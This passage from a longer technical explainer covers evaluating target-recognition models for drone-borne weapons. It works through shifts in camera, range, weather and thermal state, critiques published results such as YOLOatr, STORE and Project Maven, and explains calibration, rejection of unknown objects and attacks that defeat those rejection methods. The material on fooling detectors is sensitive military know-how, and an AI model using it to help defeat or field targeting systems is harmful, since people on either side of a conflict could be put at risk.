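Retraining reveals flaws in the catalogue. To test the finished model that the weapon will carry, the evaluator can move each vehicle onto a different background and see whether the model's output changes. Shaya cites work by Geng and co-workers in which accuracy on MSTAR fell to 50–60% after such a swap. Swapping backgrounds avoids the blank areas that might confuse a finished model, though a badly made cut-out can leave a visible edge. For a detector, which searches a whole frame, the simplest background test uses pictures of the same places after the vehicles have left. Any box the model draws there is a false alarm, and if these boxes cluster where vehicles used to stand, the model has learned to recognise the place.

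## Testing with other sensors, in other weather and at other ranges

An audit of the catalogue shows which conditions the training images cover, and a trial then measures how much accuracy the finished model loses in other conditions. To plan a trial, an evaluator needs to know how a new camera, a longer range or snowfall changes the image, because each removes different information.

### A new camera and a longer range

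Two cameras record the same tank differently. One may have fewer pixels, a softer lens, different colours or more noise, meaning random variation in brightness. In dim light a camera amplifies both the signal and the noise. It may also keep the shutter open longer, which smears the picture whenever the drone turns. A truck 400 metres away is about 30 pixel columns wide through the 60-degree lens of the earlier example. If the drone turns at 30 degrees a second and the shutter stays open for a fiftieth of a second, every point smears across about 17 columns, more than half the width of the truck.

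A manufacturer that switches to a cheaper camera changes the model's input, even if the model stays the same. This is also true of radar, where Zhou and colleagues describe the statistics of SAR images as highly sensitive to changes in sensor and resolution.

A longer range leaves fewer pixels on the target. For a lens of focal length f and a sensor whose pixels are a distance p apart, an object of size L at range R covers

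n = L × f / (p × R)

pixels. Take a thermal camera with 640 by 512 pixels spaced 12 micrometres apart and a 25-millimetre lens, which gives a view about 17 degrees wide. A truck 7 metres long and 2.5 metres high, seen from the side at 1,000 metres, covers 7 × 0.025 / (0.000012 × 1,000) = 14.6 columns. The same formula gives 5.2 rows.

| Range | Columns | Rows | Pixels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
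| 250 m | 58 | 21 | 1,215 |
| 500 m | 29 | 10 | 304 |
| 1,000 m | 15 | 5 | 76 |
| 2,000 m | 7 | 3 | 19 |

Doubling the range cuts the number of pixels covering the truck to a quarter. Detection studies commonly define an object as small if it covers fewer than 1,024 pixels (32 by 32), and with this camera the truck falls below that size at about 270 metres. At 2 kilometres, the cab, wheels and load bed that would distinguish it from an armoured vehicle blur together.

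Many detectors also shrink each frame before processing it, often to 640 pixels across. A truck 30 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide frame is then 10 pixels wide. A buyer should ask how many pixels of the target reach the network at the claimed range, not just the camera's resolution.

### Fog, rain, snow and dust

Fog scatters light, so a distant vehicle fades into uniform grey. Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the original contrast remains. The loss is exponential, so at range R in visibility V the remaining share is 0.05^(R/V). With 1 kilometre of visibility, a vehicle keeps 47% of its contrast at 250 metres and 22% at 500. Thermal cameras work better than ordinary cameras in thin smoke and haze, but they lose most of that advantage in thick fog because its droplets are about as large as the wavelengths they record, or larger.

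Rain streaks the picture and leaves drops on the lens. A drop can cover far more of the frame than the target does. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a history of the Pentagon's Project Maven, told The Wire China that a single drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking on drone boats with only one camera. Rain also wets and cools exposed surfaces, which reduces the temperature differences that a thermal camera relies on.

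Snow can make a vehicle easier to notice but harder to identify. A dark truck stands out on white ground, but automatic exposure adjusts for the bright snow and may turn the truck into a black shape without detail. Snow on a parked vehicle hides its edges. A vehicle driving over dry ground raises dust that hides its wheels or tracks and often its rear half.

### Heat that fades or reverses

A thermal camera depends on the difference in apparent temperature between a vehicle and its surroundings. In sunshine, the thin metal skin of a parked truck usually warms faster than the soil, so the truck looks bright. The skin also cools faster after sunset, and by midnight the truck may look dark against ground that is still warm from the day. Typically once in the morning and once in the evening, the two apparent temperatures match and the truck's outline almost disappears, which engineers call thermal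 crossover.

A running engine adds a hot patch around the engine deck and exhaust, and driving warms the tyres or tracks. These patches fade in the hours after the vehicle stops. If a developer films every vehicle in the catalogue while it is being driven, the model may learn the hot patches as a shortcut and then miss a truck that has been parked overnight.

### Thermal detectors at new ranges and in new places

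The DSIAC collection, which the US Army recorded for ATR developers, contains thermal video of vehicles in a desert. Each vehicle drove in a circle at 10 miles an hour while a camera filmed it for one minute. The Army repeated this at nine distances from 1 to 5 kilometres, once by day and once by night at each distance.

In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a modified YOLOv5 detector on four of these vehicles: a T-72 tank, a wheeled armoured vehicle, a pickup and an SUV. The training images showed the vehicles at 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 kilometres. The team tested the model first at the same four distances and then at 3 kilometres.

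| Model | Same distances | 3 km |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, unmodified | 99.4% | 26.3% |
| YOLOatr | 99.6% | 37.7% |

The figures are mean average precision. The 99.6% came from test data that hardly differed from the training data. The collection has only one clip for each combination of vehicle, distance and time of day, so training and test frames came from the same clips. At 30 frames a second, the vehicle moves about 15 centimetres between frames, so if the team assigned frames at random, most test frames had a near-copy in the training set.

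The 3-kilometre test is stricter, but it still differed little from the training conditions, since the vehicles and the desert were the same. A vehicle at 3 kilometres is only a sixth narrower in pixels than at 2.5 kilometres, where the model must have scored close to 100% to reach its average. The vehicles' smaller size therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop in the score. The model may have learned the particular clips, including the ground behind each vehicle.

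At 3 kilometres, YOLOatr found 44% of the vehicles, and 51% of its detections were correct. Its average precision was 62.2% for the T-72, 39.3% for the SUV and 16.3% for the pickup. Safdar and colleagues attribute the tank's higher score to its larger size and stronger heat signature. For a buyer who expects to meet vehicles at distances missing from the catalogue, the second column is a better guide than their description of the model as reliable out to 5 kilometres with up to 99.6% accuracy.

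A fairer test withholds whole collections from training. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO did this with thermal drone images of road vehicles in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026). They trained a detector on three collections, filmed mostly from 40 to 120 metres up, and tested it on two others. The detector had to find vehicles but not classify them. It reached a mean average precision of 50.8% on Kust4K, a collection with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6% on VTUAV, filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up. Camera, place and height all changed together, so the effect of height can't be isolated from these results.

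The team then tried to recover the lost performance without thermal images from the new places. It took colour photographs from the two test collections, excluding the images reserved for testing, and used an image generator to turn them into artificial thermal images. Adding these to the training set raised the scores to 60.1% and 38.4%, and giving the generator more varied instructions added another 3.3 points on VTUAV. Detectors trained on real thermal images from the same collections still did better. The vehicle temperatures in the artificial images are guesses, because a colour photograph does not record whether the engine had been running or how hot the previous afternoon was.

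An army might use this method if it had colour footage of a front but no thermal footage. It would still need real thermal images for the trial, since artificial ones would test the model on the generator's approximations of thermal imagery.

### The European STORE study

Civilian image collections contain no tanks, and public military collections are few and old. The STORE project, paid for by the European Defence Fund, recorded a new collection at a military site in Fontevraud-l'Abbaye, France, and a test facility near Kongsberg, Norway. Only the project's partners have access to it, so no publicly available model can have been trained on its images.

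*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of models on 3,316 frames from 80 STORE videos, in which human annotators had marked 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles. Most of the military vehicles were Soviet designs: T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicle, the MT-LB armoured carrier, and the 2S1 and 2S3 self-propelled howitzers. The footage also shows Finnish and Swiss armoured vehicles and civilian cars and vans. It includes both snow and milder weather with some rain, and trees hide some of the targets.

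Six of the families were versions of YOLO. The other two, RT-DETR and D-FINE, are DETR detectors, which produce a final set of boxes directly and don't need the usual step of deleting overlapping ones. The team ran every model as released, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on VisDrone, a public collection of drone images from Chinese cities and suburbs, and ran it again. These are some of the results, as average precision under the usual 50% overlap rule.

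| Model | Air, as released | Air, fine-tuned | Ground, as released | Ground, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (large) | 15.4% | 18.5% | 22.6% | 13.1% |
| YOLO11 (extra large) | 13.3% | 18.8% | 26.7% | 10.6% |
| YOLO-World (extra large) | 15.8% | 19.2% | 28.3% | 14.6% |
| D-FINE (medium) | 16.9% | 23.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| RT-DETR (R50) | 17.5% | 27.1% | 26.9% | 18.9% |
| RT-DETR (R101) | 18.7% | 25.8% | 29.7% | 21.9% |

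The best models approached 30% on views from either the air or the ground. Fine-tuning on civilian drone images improved every listed model's results on aerial views but worsened them on ground-level views. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that the models already had some skill at ground-level views because most of their original training images were taken from the ground. An army that fine-tunes a model for its drones should therefore test it again before putting it on a ground vehicle.

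Scores depended heavily on object size. On a stricter measure, which averages results over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, the larger RT-DETR model scored 7.7% on small objects, 25.0% on medium ones and 54.9% on large ones. No model reached 10% on small objects seen from the air, which is how most targets first appear to a drone.

For scoring, the team merged all vehicles into a single class, because the models had learned civilian categories, with no class for tanks. The released models got full credit for a T-72 even if they had labelled it a train or a boat. The study therefore didn't test whether any model can tell a T-72 from a T-62, or a tank from a van.

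Annotators included a tank's gun barrel in its box, while the models often left it out. A T-72's hull is about 6.9 metres long, and with the gun pointing forward the tank measures about 9.5 metres. From the side, a box around the hull alone overlaps the full box by about 73%, so it passes the overlap thresholds up to 70% but fails those from 75% to 95%. Some of the low scores on the stricter measure therefore come from tanks that a model found but boxed without the barrel.

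The study also cannot measure the effect of snow. All the aerial footage came from Fontevraud and all the ground footage from snowy Kongsberg, Norway, so viewpoint and site changed together. Most of the released models scored higher on the Kongsberg footage, but the targets there were also larger in the picture.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that armed forces still need in-domain training, which means training on images of the military vehicles and conditions the model will meet. The low scores make this likely, but the team used STORE only for testing, so the study does not show how much such training would improve the scores. The team plans to train a model on STORE next.

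### Two American cases

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, relayed in December 2021 by Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021), describes an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. Developers first gave the program data from a sensor that looked at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then switched to another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said the program was right about 25% of the time. He was more worried that it was highly confident in its answers.

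The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. That is a large change, although Defense One called it a "subtle tweak", and the result doesn't show which of the three lowered the accuracy. Simpson blamed the training data. He did not give the number of images or explain what counted as a right answer, so the 25% figure is more useful as a warning than as an estimate of any other system's accuracy.

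The second case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its main product is a software platform, not an onboard recognition system. The platform displays detections from many sources on a map, where people check them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the US command for the Middle East fed it from 179 data sources in 2024. Maven's models can run on servers and have analysts to check their output, so a buyer cannot apply its accuracy figures to a small model on a drone. But the figures come from a real war and cover a change of weather.

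Bloomberg published the best-known figures, and York (2024) repeated them that April in *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. It is unclear whether the soldiers' accuracy also fell in snow. Later reports describe the test differently. Tech Brew applies the 60% and 84% to identifying objects in general, such as telling a truck from a tree. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no baseline for humans, which makes the 84% harder to interpret.

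Newer accounts add detail but do not replace those figures. *Point, click, destroy (2026)*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, Manson says, the models failed in snow and could not tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. Detection scores of 10% to 30% began to recover after the Americans collected new images and had the suppliers retrain the models. She gave no final score and stressed that the work took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

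The same review also reports that Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early use in Somalia. CSIS describes Maven's performance as much improved since 2024, but bases this on how quickly a small staff can process targets, which does not measure recognition accuracy. Tech Brew's coverage of the Iran war still relied on the 2024 percentages.

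Some of Maven's work may now be closer to onboard recognition. According to the review *Point, click, destroy*, weapons now contain algorithms that the project developed, and Manson's book describes a loitering munition called Goalkeeper that could find and attack targets on its own. The review gives no accuracy figures for Goalkeeper.

### Changing one condition at a time

The Air Force learned that its program had failed but not why. Testers can avoid this by starting with the sensor, range and weather that the catalogue covers best, then changing one condition while keeping the others fixed.

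To test a new camera, the evaluator can mount it beside the old one on a drone, so that both film the same vehicles on the same flight. Testing at a new range takes more care because changing the range can also change the viewing angle, which can sharply reduce accuracy by itself. A drone that filmed a truck 400 metres ahead must fly twice as high to keep the same angle when the truck is 800 metres ahead.

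The evaluator can also shrink close-up pictures until the truck has as many pixels as it would at 800 metres. If the model does well on the shrunken pictures but badly on real ones from 800 metres, the main problem is something other than the number of pixels, possibly haze, vibration or a different background.

Evaluators cannot control the weather, but they can leave a vehicle in the same spot and film it on several days as the weather changes. For a thermal camera, they can film the vehicle before dawn with a cold engine, again after half an hour of driving, and then every hour while it cools. Adding artificial fog or snow to pictures with software is a cheap way to find weak points early. It cannot replace tests in real weather, because it reproduces only the effects its programmers thought of.

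Three cameras, four ranges, five kinds of weather and three engine states make 180 combinations. Testing the baseline and every combination that differs from it in only one condition takes 12 tests. These tests show which conditions do the most harm on their own, but they cannot predict the result when several change together.

Suppose a model finds 90% of vehicles at baseline, 80% at long range and 70% in snow. If snow reduced detections by the same proportion at long range as at baseline, the model would find about 62% of vehicles at long range in snow. The true figure could be far lower, because snow may cover the few details still visible from far away. The evaluator should therefore also test combinations of conditions that are likely in the planned use, such as a cold truck at long range on a winter morning.

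### Holding out whole sites and days

The test should use places and days from which the developer has no images. Otherwise the model may recognise the ground, the light or one particular vehicle, as it probably did in the DSIAC clips. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios (2026)* applies this rule to civilian traffic cameras. One of its experiments trains models on four collections (46,146 samples) and tests them on three others (38,689 samples). A check for individual vehicles that appear in more than one collection found 94 shared by two of them. An army with only two captured launchers should make the same check and keep one launcher out of training.

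The developer should not use the results to adjust the model and then retake the same test, because after a few rounds the test images would in effect have become training data. The evaluator therefore needs to keep some sites and days in reserve for testing later versions.

Counting frames makes a trial look larger than it is, because neighbouring frames are much alike. STORE's 3,316 frames come from 80 videos, only 13 of them filmed from the air. It is safer to count passes, treating each approach to a vehicle as one result. Even after 30 independent passes without a miss, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

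### Reporting the worst condition

Before the trial, the evaluator should set the confidence threshold to the value the weapon will use, and then report results for each condition separately. In an invented example, a model uses a thermal camera to search for trucks.

| Condition | Passes | Trucks found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 100 | 92 | 92% |
| Night, warm engine | 40 | 36 | 90% |
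| Night, cold engine | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Snow | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All passes | 180 | 147 | 82% |

The 82% mostly reflects how many flights took place on clear days. If half of all passes in a winter campaign were in snow and the rest had the same mix of weather as in the trial, the model would find about 63% of the trucks. In snow it would find 40%, which is the figure an officer needs when deciding whether to launch on a snowy morning.

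It is also the least certain one, because it rests on 20 passes, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. More flights on clear days would not narrow that range, so the trial should use its remaining flights to test the conditions with the worst results.

False alarms should have their own column in the results, measured per square kilometre searched or per hour of flight. At the rate reported for Maven in Ukraine, a drone searching a strip 200 metres wide along 10 kilometres of road would report 20 targets that were not there. The rate for the drone being tested may be quite different, and it can change with the weather, as the share of trucks found does. The trial should therefore include flights over empty ground in every condition.

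## Reading the model's confidence and handling objects it does not know

Nobody can check the model's answers in flight, so the confidence score is often the only warning that an answer is wrong. The experimental US Air Force program gave high confidence scores to answers that were mostly wrong. An evaluator therefore has to test the scores as well as the answers, and also test whether the model can decline to answer when an object is missing from its catalogue.

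### How a network can be sure and wrong

For each training image, the software computes a penalty, usually −log p, where p is the network's confidence score for the correct class, and adjusts the network to reduce it. The penalty is 0.11 at a score of 90% and 0.01 at 99%, so training keeps raising the scores long after the network classifies the images correctly. A large network can reach scores of almost 100% on every training image. It then tends to give similarly high scores to new images, including those it misclassifies.

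Unfamiliar objects can score even higher than familiar ones. Suppose a toy model separates tanks from trucks by height alone, with the boundary at 2.6 metres, and gives an object h metres high a tank score of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(2.6 − h)))

A tank 2.2 metres high scores 88% as a tank, but a car 1.4 metres high scores 99.8% because it is further from the boundary than any tank. Real networks use many more features, but they also separate classes by boundaries, and ordinary training does not limit a class to objects that resemble its training images.

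### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence scores and the share of answers that are correct. In a well-calibrated model, 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are right. To measure the disagreement, evaluators sort the answers into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

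ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The following numbers are invented.

| Score | Answers | Average score | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 84% | 12 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 10 points. The gap is widest in the top bin, which matters most for a weapon that acts only on high scores.

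A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave every answer a score of 74%, and was right 74% of the time, would have an ECE of zero, but its scores couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Errors can also cancel out. If the scores are too high for trucks and too low for tanks, a bin with both may look well calibrated. For a detector, the ECE also leaves out the vehicles the detector missed, since they have no score.

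### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had worsened in newer networks even as their error rates fell. The simplest remedy it tested, temperature scaling, was often also the most effective. The developer divides every raw score by the same number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax function:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

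The combine harvester in the earlier example had raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for tank, truck and artillery piece, which gave "tank" a confidence of 79%. With T = 2, the confidences are 59% for tank, 28% for truck and 13% for artillery piece. The developer chooses the T that best fits labelled images held back from training. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that dividing the scores by T leaves accuracy unchanged, because the highest raw score stays the highest. The model therefore still labels the harvester a tank, with enough confidence to pass a threshold of 50%.

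A single T corrects the average overconfidence on the images the developer used to choose it. Suppose that on clear days the corrected model has an average score of 90% and is right 90% of the time. In snow its accuracy might fall to 60% while its average score falls only to 82%. A higher T would fix the scores in snow but make them too low on clear days, and the weapon has no labelled images in flight for choosing a new T. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared many methods of estimating uncertainty on shifted data. Accuracy and calibration both got worse, according to the summary in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The evaluator should therefore compute the ECE separately for each condition in the trial.

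### Rare targets

False alarms make up a larger share of a model's reports when targets are rare, and a distribution shift makes this worse. Suppose a drone passes 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them military. If the model detects 90% of the military vehicles and raises a false alarm on 2% of the civilian ones, it produces 45 true reports and 19 false ones, so 70% of its reports are right. If a distribution shift moves the rates to 60% and 5%, it produces 30 true reports and about 47 false ones, so only 39% are right. The rise in the false alarm rate from 2% to 5% adds about 28 false reports because it applies to 950 civilian vehicles.

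In general, for a military share π, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, the share of correct reports is

π × d / (π × d + (1 − π) × f)

The same problem affects confidence scores. Suppose a developer calibrates a model on a test set with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, so that a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle is military. On a road where one vehicle in twenty is military, the odds for the same score are 19 times lower, at 9 to 19, which is a probability of 32%. A user who knows the share of military traffic can make this correction, as long as each kind of vehicle still looks as it did in the test set.

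Requiring the same answer in ten consecutive frames removes few of these false alarms, because a van that looks like a military truck in one frame will usually look like one in the next.

### Declining on a low score

An ordinary detector already has a crude way to reject uncertain detections, since it discards every box with a confidence score below a threshold. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), developers usually pick the threshold that gives the best average precision on the known classes. This choice doesn't take unknown objects into account, so the detector may label one as a known class or ignore it.

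For a classifier, the simplest rule is to answer only if the highest confidence score reaches a threshold t:

max p_i ≥ t

The harvester shows the weakness of this rule, since it stayed a tank at 79% even when every raw score was 10 lower.

The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

E(x) = −log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

High energy means that all the raw scores are low, so the model rejects an input when E is above a threshold. The harvester's energy is −2.2 in the original version and 7.8 in the version with lower raw scores, so a threshold of zero would reject only the second. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compared the two rules on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs. At a fixed detection rate of 95%, the energy score lowered the average error rate by 18 points.

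### Distance from the training images

The last layers of a network turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, from which it computes the raw scores. A developer can store the average features μ_c of each class and measure how far a new image's features, h, lie from the nearest average. The Mahalanobis distance also allows for how much the class varies:

d_c(h) = √((h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (h − μ_c))

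Σ_c is the covariance matrix of the class, which records how its features vary together. A deviation counts more in directions where the training images vary little. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), which identifies drones by their radio signals, rejects a signal if its distance to the nearest class is more than three standard deviations above that class's average. If the distances followed a normal distribution and receiving conditions were the same as in training, this rule would reject only about one in 740 signals from known drones.

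Another version, which needs no class averages, measures the distance from the new image's features to those of its k-th nearest training image. It declines to classify the image if that distance is unusually large.

### An extra class for unknown objects

Open-set recognition is the task of classifying known objects correctly while rejecting unknown ones. *OSAD* (2024), a paper on detecting aircraft in SAR images, describes OpenMax as the first such method for deep networks. OpenMax looks at the training images that lie furthest from their class average and fits a curve to those distances. The curve gives each class i a share u_i between 0 and 1, which grows as the new image moves past the edge of the class. The method moves that share of the raw score to an extra class, number 0:

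z'_i = (1 − u_i) × z_i  and  z'_0 = u₁z₁ + u₂z₂ + … + u_K z_K

Softmax then runs over all K + 1 classes. If the harvester lies well outside the tank class, with u = 0.6 for tank and 0 for the others, the tank's raw score drops from 2.0 to 0.8 and the unknown class gets 1.2. The resulting probabilities are 44% for unknown, 29% for tank, 22% for truck and 5% for artillery piece.

*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei and VS, 2022) adds a separate yes-or-no classifier for the known categories to a recognition network. The resulting network outperformed many existing open-set methods on DSIAC, the US Army's thermal collection.

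### Ensembles and conformal prediction

An ensemble is a group of networks that a developer trains on the same catalogue from different random starting points. If they disagree about an image, the system declines. One measure of disagreement is the variance of the confidence scores across the networks, averaged over the classes:

u(x) = (1/K) × (Var(p₁) + Var(p₂) + … + Var(p_K))

An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computing of one, which is a lot for a drone's small chip. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble by running one network several times with a different random part switched off each time, which also multiplies the running time. Neither method guarantees good confidence scores. In *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of three-dimensional object detection, the two baselines (apparently an ensemble and dropout) were poorly calibrated even without a distribution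 shift.

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of one. The developer sets aside n labelled images and computes 1 − p for each, where p is the score of its correct class. After sorting the results from smallest to largest, the developer takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit q. For a new image x the set is

C(x) = {y : 1 − p_y(x) ≤ q}

With 99 images and α = 0.1, q is the 90th value. If q is 0.85, the set holds every class that scores at least 15%. The harvester's scores were 79%, 18% and 4%, so its set is {tank, truck}. Designers could allow a weapon to attack only when the set contains exactly one class, and that class is a permitted target.

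For any network, the set contains the correct class at least 90% of the time as long as the new images are exchangeable with the set-aside ones. *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024) states this condition, which roughly means that the order of the images carries no information. The guarantee is an average over all images, so coverage could be 95% on clear days and 55% in snow if one image in eight shows snow. It also doesn't apply to the harvester, whose correct class is missing from the catalogue and so can never be in the set.

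### Tests of unknown-object detection

Researchers usually summarise these methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unknown object gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing gives 50%. A buyer instead needs to know what share of known objects the system rejects when its threshold is strict enough to catch, say, 95% of the unknown ones.

A score can have a fairly high AUROC and still reject many known images. *Open Horizons* (2025) compared the top score, energy and two distance scores on three pretrained image networks. With the best network, all four had an AUROC between 84% and 88%, but catching 95% of the unknown images meant rejecting 38% to 52% of the known ones. With ResNet-50, an older network, it meant rejecting 85% to 95%, and the two distance scores did worst, at 92% and 95%.

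*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. It trained each classifier on two of these types and checked whether the classifier's uncertainty scores separated the third type from those two. Images in the FUSARShip dataset have a resolution of about 1.5 metres, and those in OpenSARShip about 20 metres. Each figure below is the AUROC of whichever of six pretrained models did best in that case, so the results look better than those of any model chosen in advance.

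| Collection and missing type | Top score | Dropout | Distance to nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip, cargo | 62.9% | 51.7% | 59.6% |
| FUSARShip, fishing | 42.1% | 49.0% | 66.3% |
| FUSARShip, tanker | 42.5% | 50.2% | 87.9% |
| OpenSARShip, cargo | 45.8% | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| OpenSARShip, fishing | 75.0% | 52.0% | 82.9% |
| OpenSARShip, tanker | 58.4% | 51.5% | 48.0% |

In three of the six cases, the top score did worse than guessing, meaning the classifiers were generally more confident about the unknown ships than the known ones. The distance score found unknown tankers well in one collection and not at all in the other. Dropout was close to guessing throughout, which Awais and colleagues attribute to using it in only the last small part of each network. They recommend distance scores, though the top score did better in two of the six cases.

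They report no error rates at a fixed threshold, although they say operational use requires such rates. At the best result, an AUROC of 88%, catching 95% of the unknown tankers would mean rejecting roughly half of the known ships. This estimate assumes that the scores of known and unknown ships follow bell curves of equal width.

Results look better in radar tests with a jammed signal. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) applied OpenMax to range profiles, which record a target's radar echo along the line of sight. The model accepted 99.75% of known targets and had an AUROC of 90.5%. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many unknown targets the model would accept at the threshold that accepts 99.75% of known ones.

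### Unfamiliar objects and familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions

A good model should decline to classify a combine harvester if its catalogue contains only military equipment, but it should still recognise a tank in snow. Researchers call the appearance of new classes semantic shift and a change in how known classes look covariate shift. Both can make an image out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and a single score may not distinguish them.

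*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) examined this on military vehicles. The team, from US Navy and Air Force research centres and the company Dynetics, trained networks on simulated SAR images of ten vehicle types with heavy random noise added. They set the nearest-neighbour distance alarm to reject 1% of images like those in training, then tested it on other images. The table gives the range of results across four networks.

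| Test images | Rejected | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured, at about the training angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured, at about 30 degrees | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | Not applicable |

All the radar images showed vehicles from the catalogue. In the noise-free simulated images, the alarm rejected between about half and nine-tenths of the vehicles, even though the networks classified nearly all of them correctly.

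The results at 30 degrees are worse for a user deciding when to trust the model. One network classified 92 of the 114 images correctly, and the alarm rejected 87 of those 92. Another classified only 30 correctly, and the alarm rejected a slightly smaller share of its images. The alarm detected the new angle in both cases but didn't show which network classified images from that angle more accurately. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their method is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

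The alarm was somewhat informative on measured images taken near the training angle. The most accurate network correctly classified 92% of the accepted images and 78% of the rejected ones. The 30-degree test was small and covered only two vehicle types. The unknown objects were photographs and pure noise, which are easy to reject. The study included no unfamiliar military vehicles, so it doesn't show whether the alarm would flag a new launcher.

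When both kinds of shift occur together, unknown objects are harder to find. In *OpenEarthSensing*, Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models on colour satellite images of 94 categories and tested them on images from other satellites, aircraft and infrared sensors. On average, the methods for detecting unknown categories performed about 20–30% worse with new viewing conditions and 30–40% worse with a new type of sensor. They often mislabelled known categories as unknown. Simple rules, including the threshold on the top score, did about as well as more elaborate ones, unlike in the ship results.

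Declining to classify some images can still help. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025), stricter filtering of unfamiliar road scenes notably improved the results on the scenes that remained. An evaluator can check whether this holds for a weapon by recording accuracy separately for accepted and rejected images, as Rainey's team did. The test can cover known and unknown vehicles, each in familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

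Snow or a new camera affects every frame, whereas a harvester affects only the boxes around it, which also helps to tell the two shifts apart. Software can therefore compare a batch of frames with the training images and warn the operator of the first kind of shift before the search begins. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested three open-source detection tools on drone imagery and found a trade-off between how well they detected shifts and how quickly they ran.

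### When an enemy chooses the inputs

All these methods rely on assumptions about the images the model will receive. An enemy who knows or guesses what is in the catalogue has a reason to make those assumptions false.

| Method | Assumption | How an enemy can make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | Unknown objects get low confidence scores | Build an object with strong features of one class |
| Energy | Unknown objects get low raw scores | Do the same |
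| Feature distance | Unknown objects lie far from the training images | Imitate features the network uses |
| OpenMax | The outermost training images mark the edge of a class | Put a false target inside the edge or a real one outside it |
| Ensemble | The networks make different mistakes | Exploit a shortcut that all of them learned from one catalogue |
| Conformal prediction | New images are exchangeable with the set-aside ones | Change the vehicles after the developer has fixed the limit |

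Attacks can also target the rejection score. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) showed that small computed changes to an image can fool methods that detect unknown objects. In *RODEO* (2025), a detector of unknown images scored 93.1% on CIFAR-10 without an attack and 0.0% under a strong one. A version trained on attacked images scored 87.4% without an attack and 70.2% under the strong one. Such attacks change the pixels directly, which is easier than changing a vehicle so that a moving camera records the right pixels.

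Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024) used a Bayesian neural network for military radar images in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*. Such a network has a range of possible values for each weight, so its answers to the same image vary. On MSTAR, its uncertainty flagged more than 80% of attacked images with fewer than 20% false alarms. If one image in a hundred were an attack and the rates were exactly 80% and 20%, only about 4% of the alarms would be correct.

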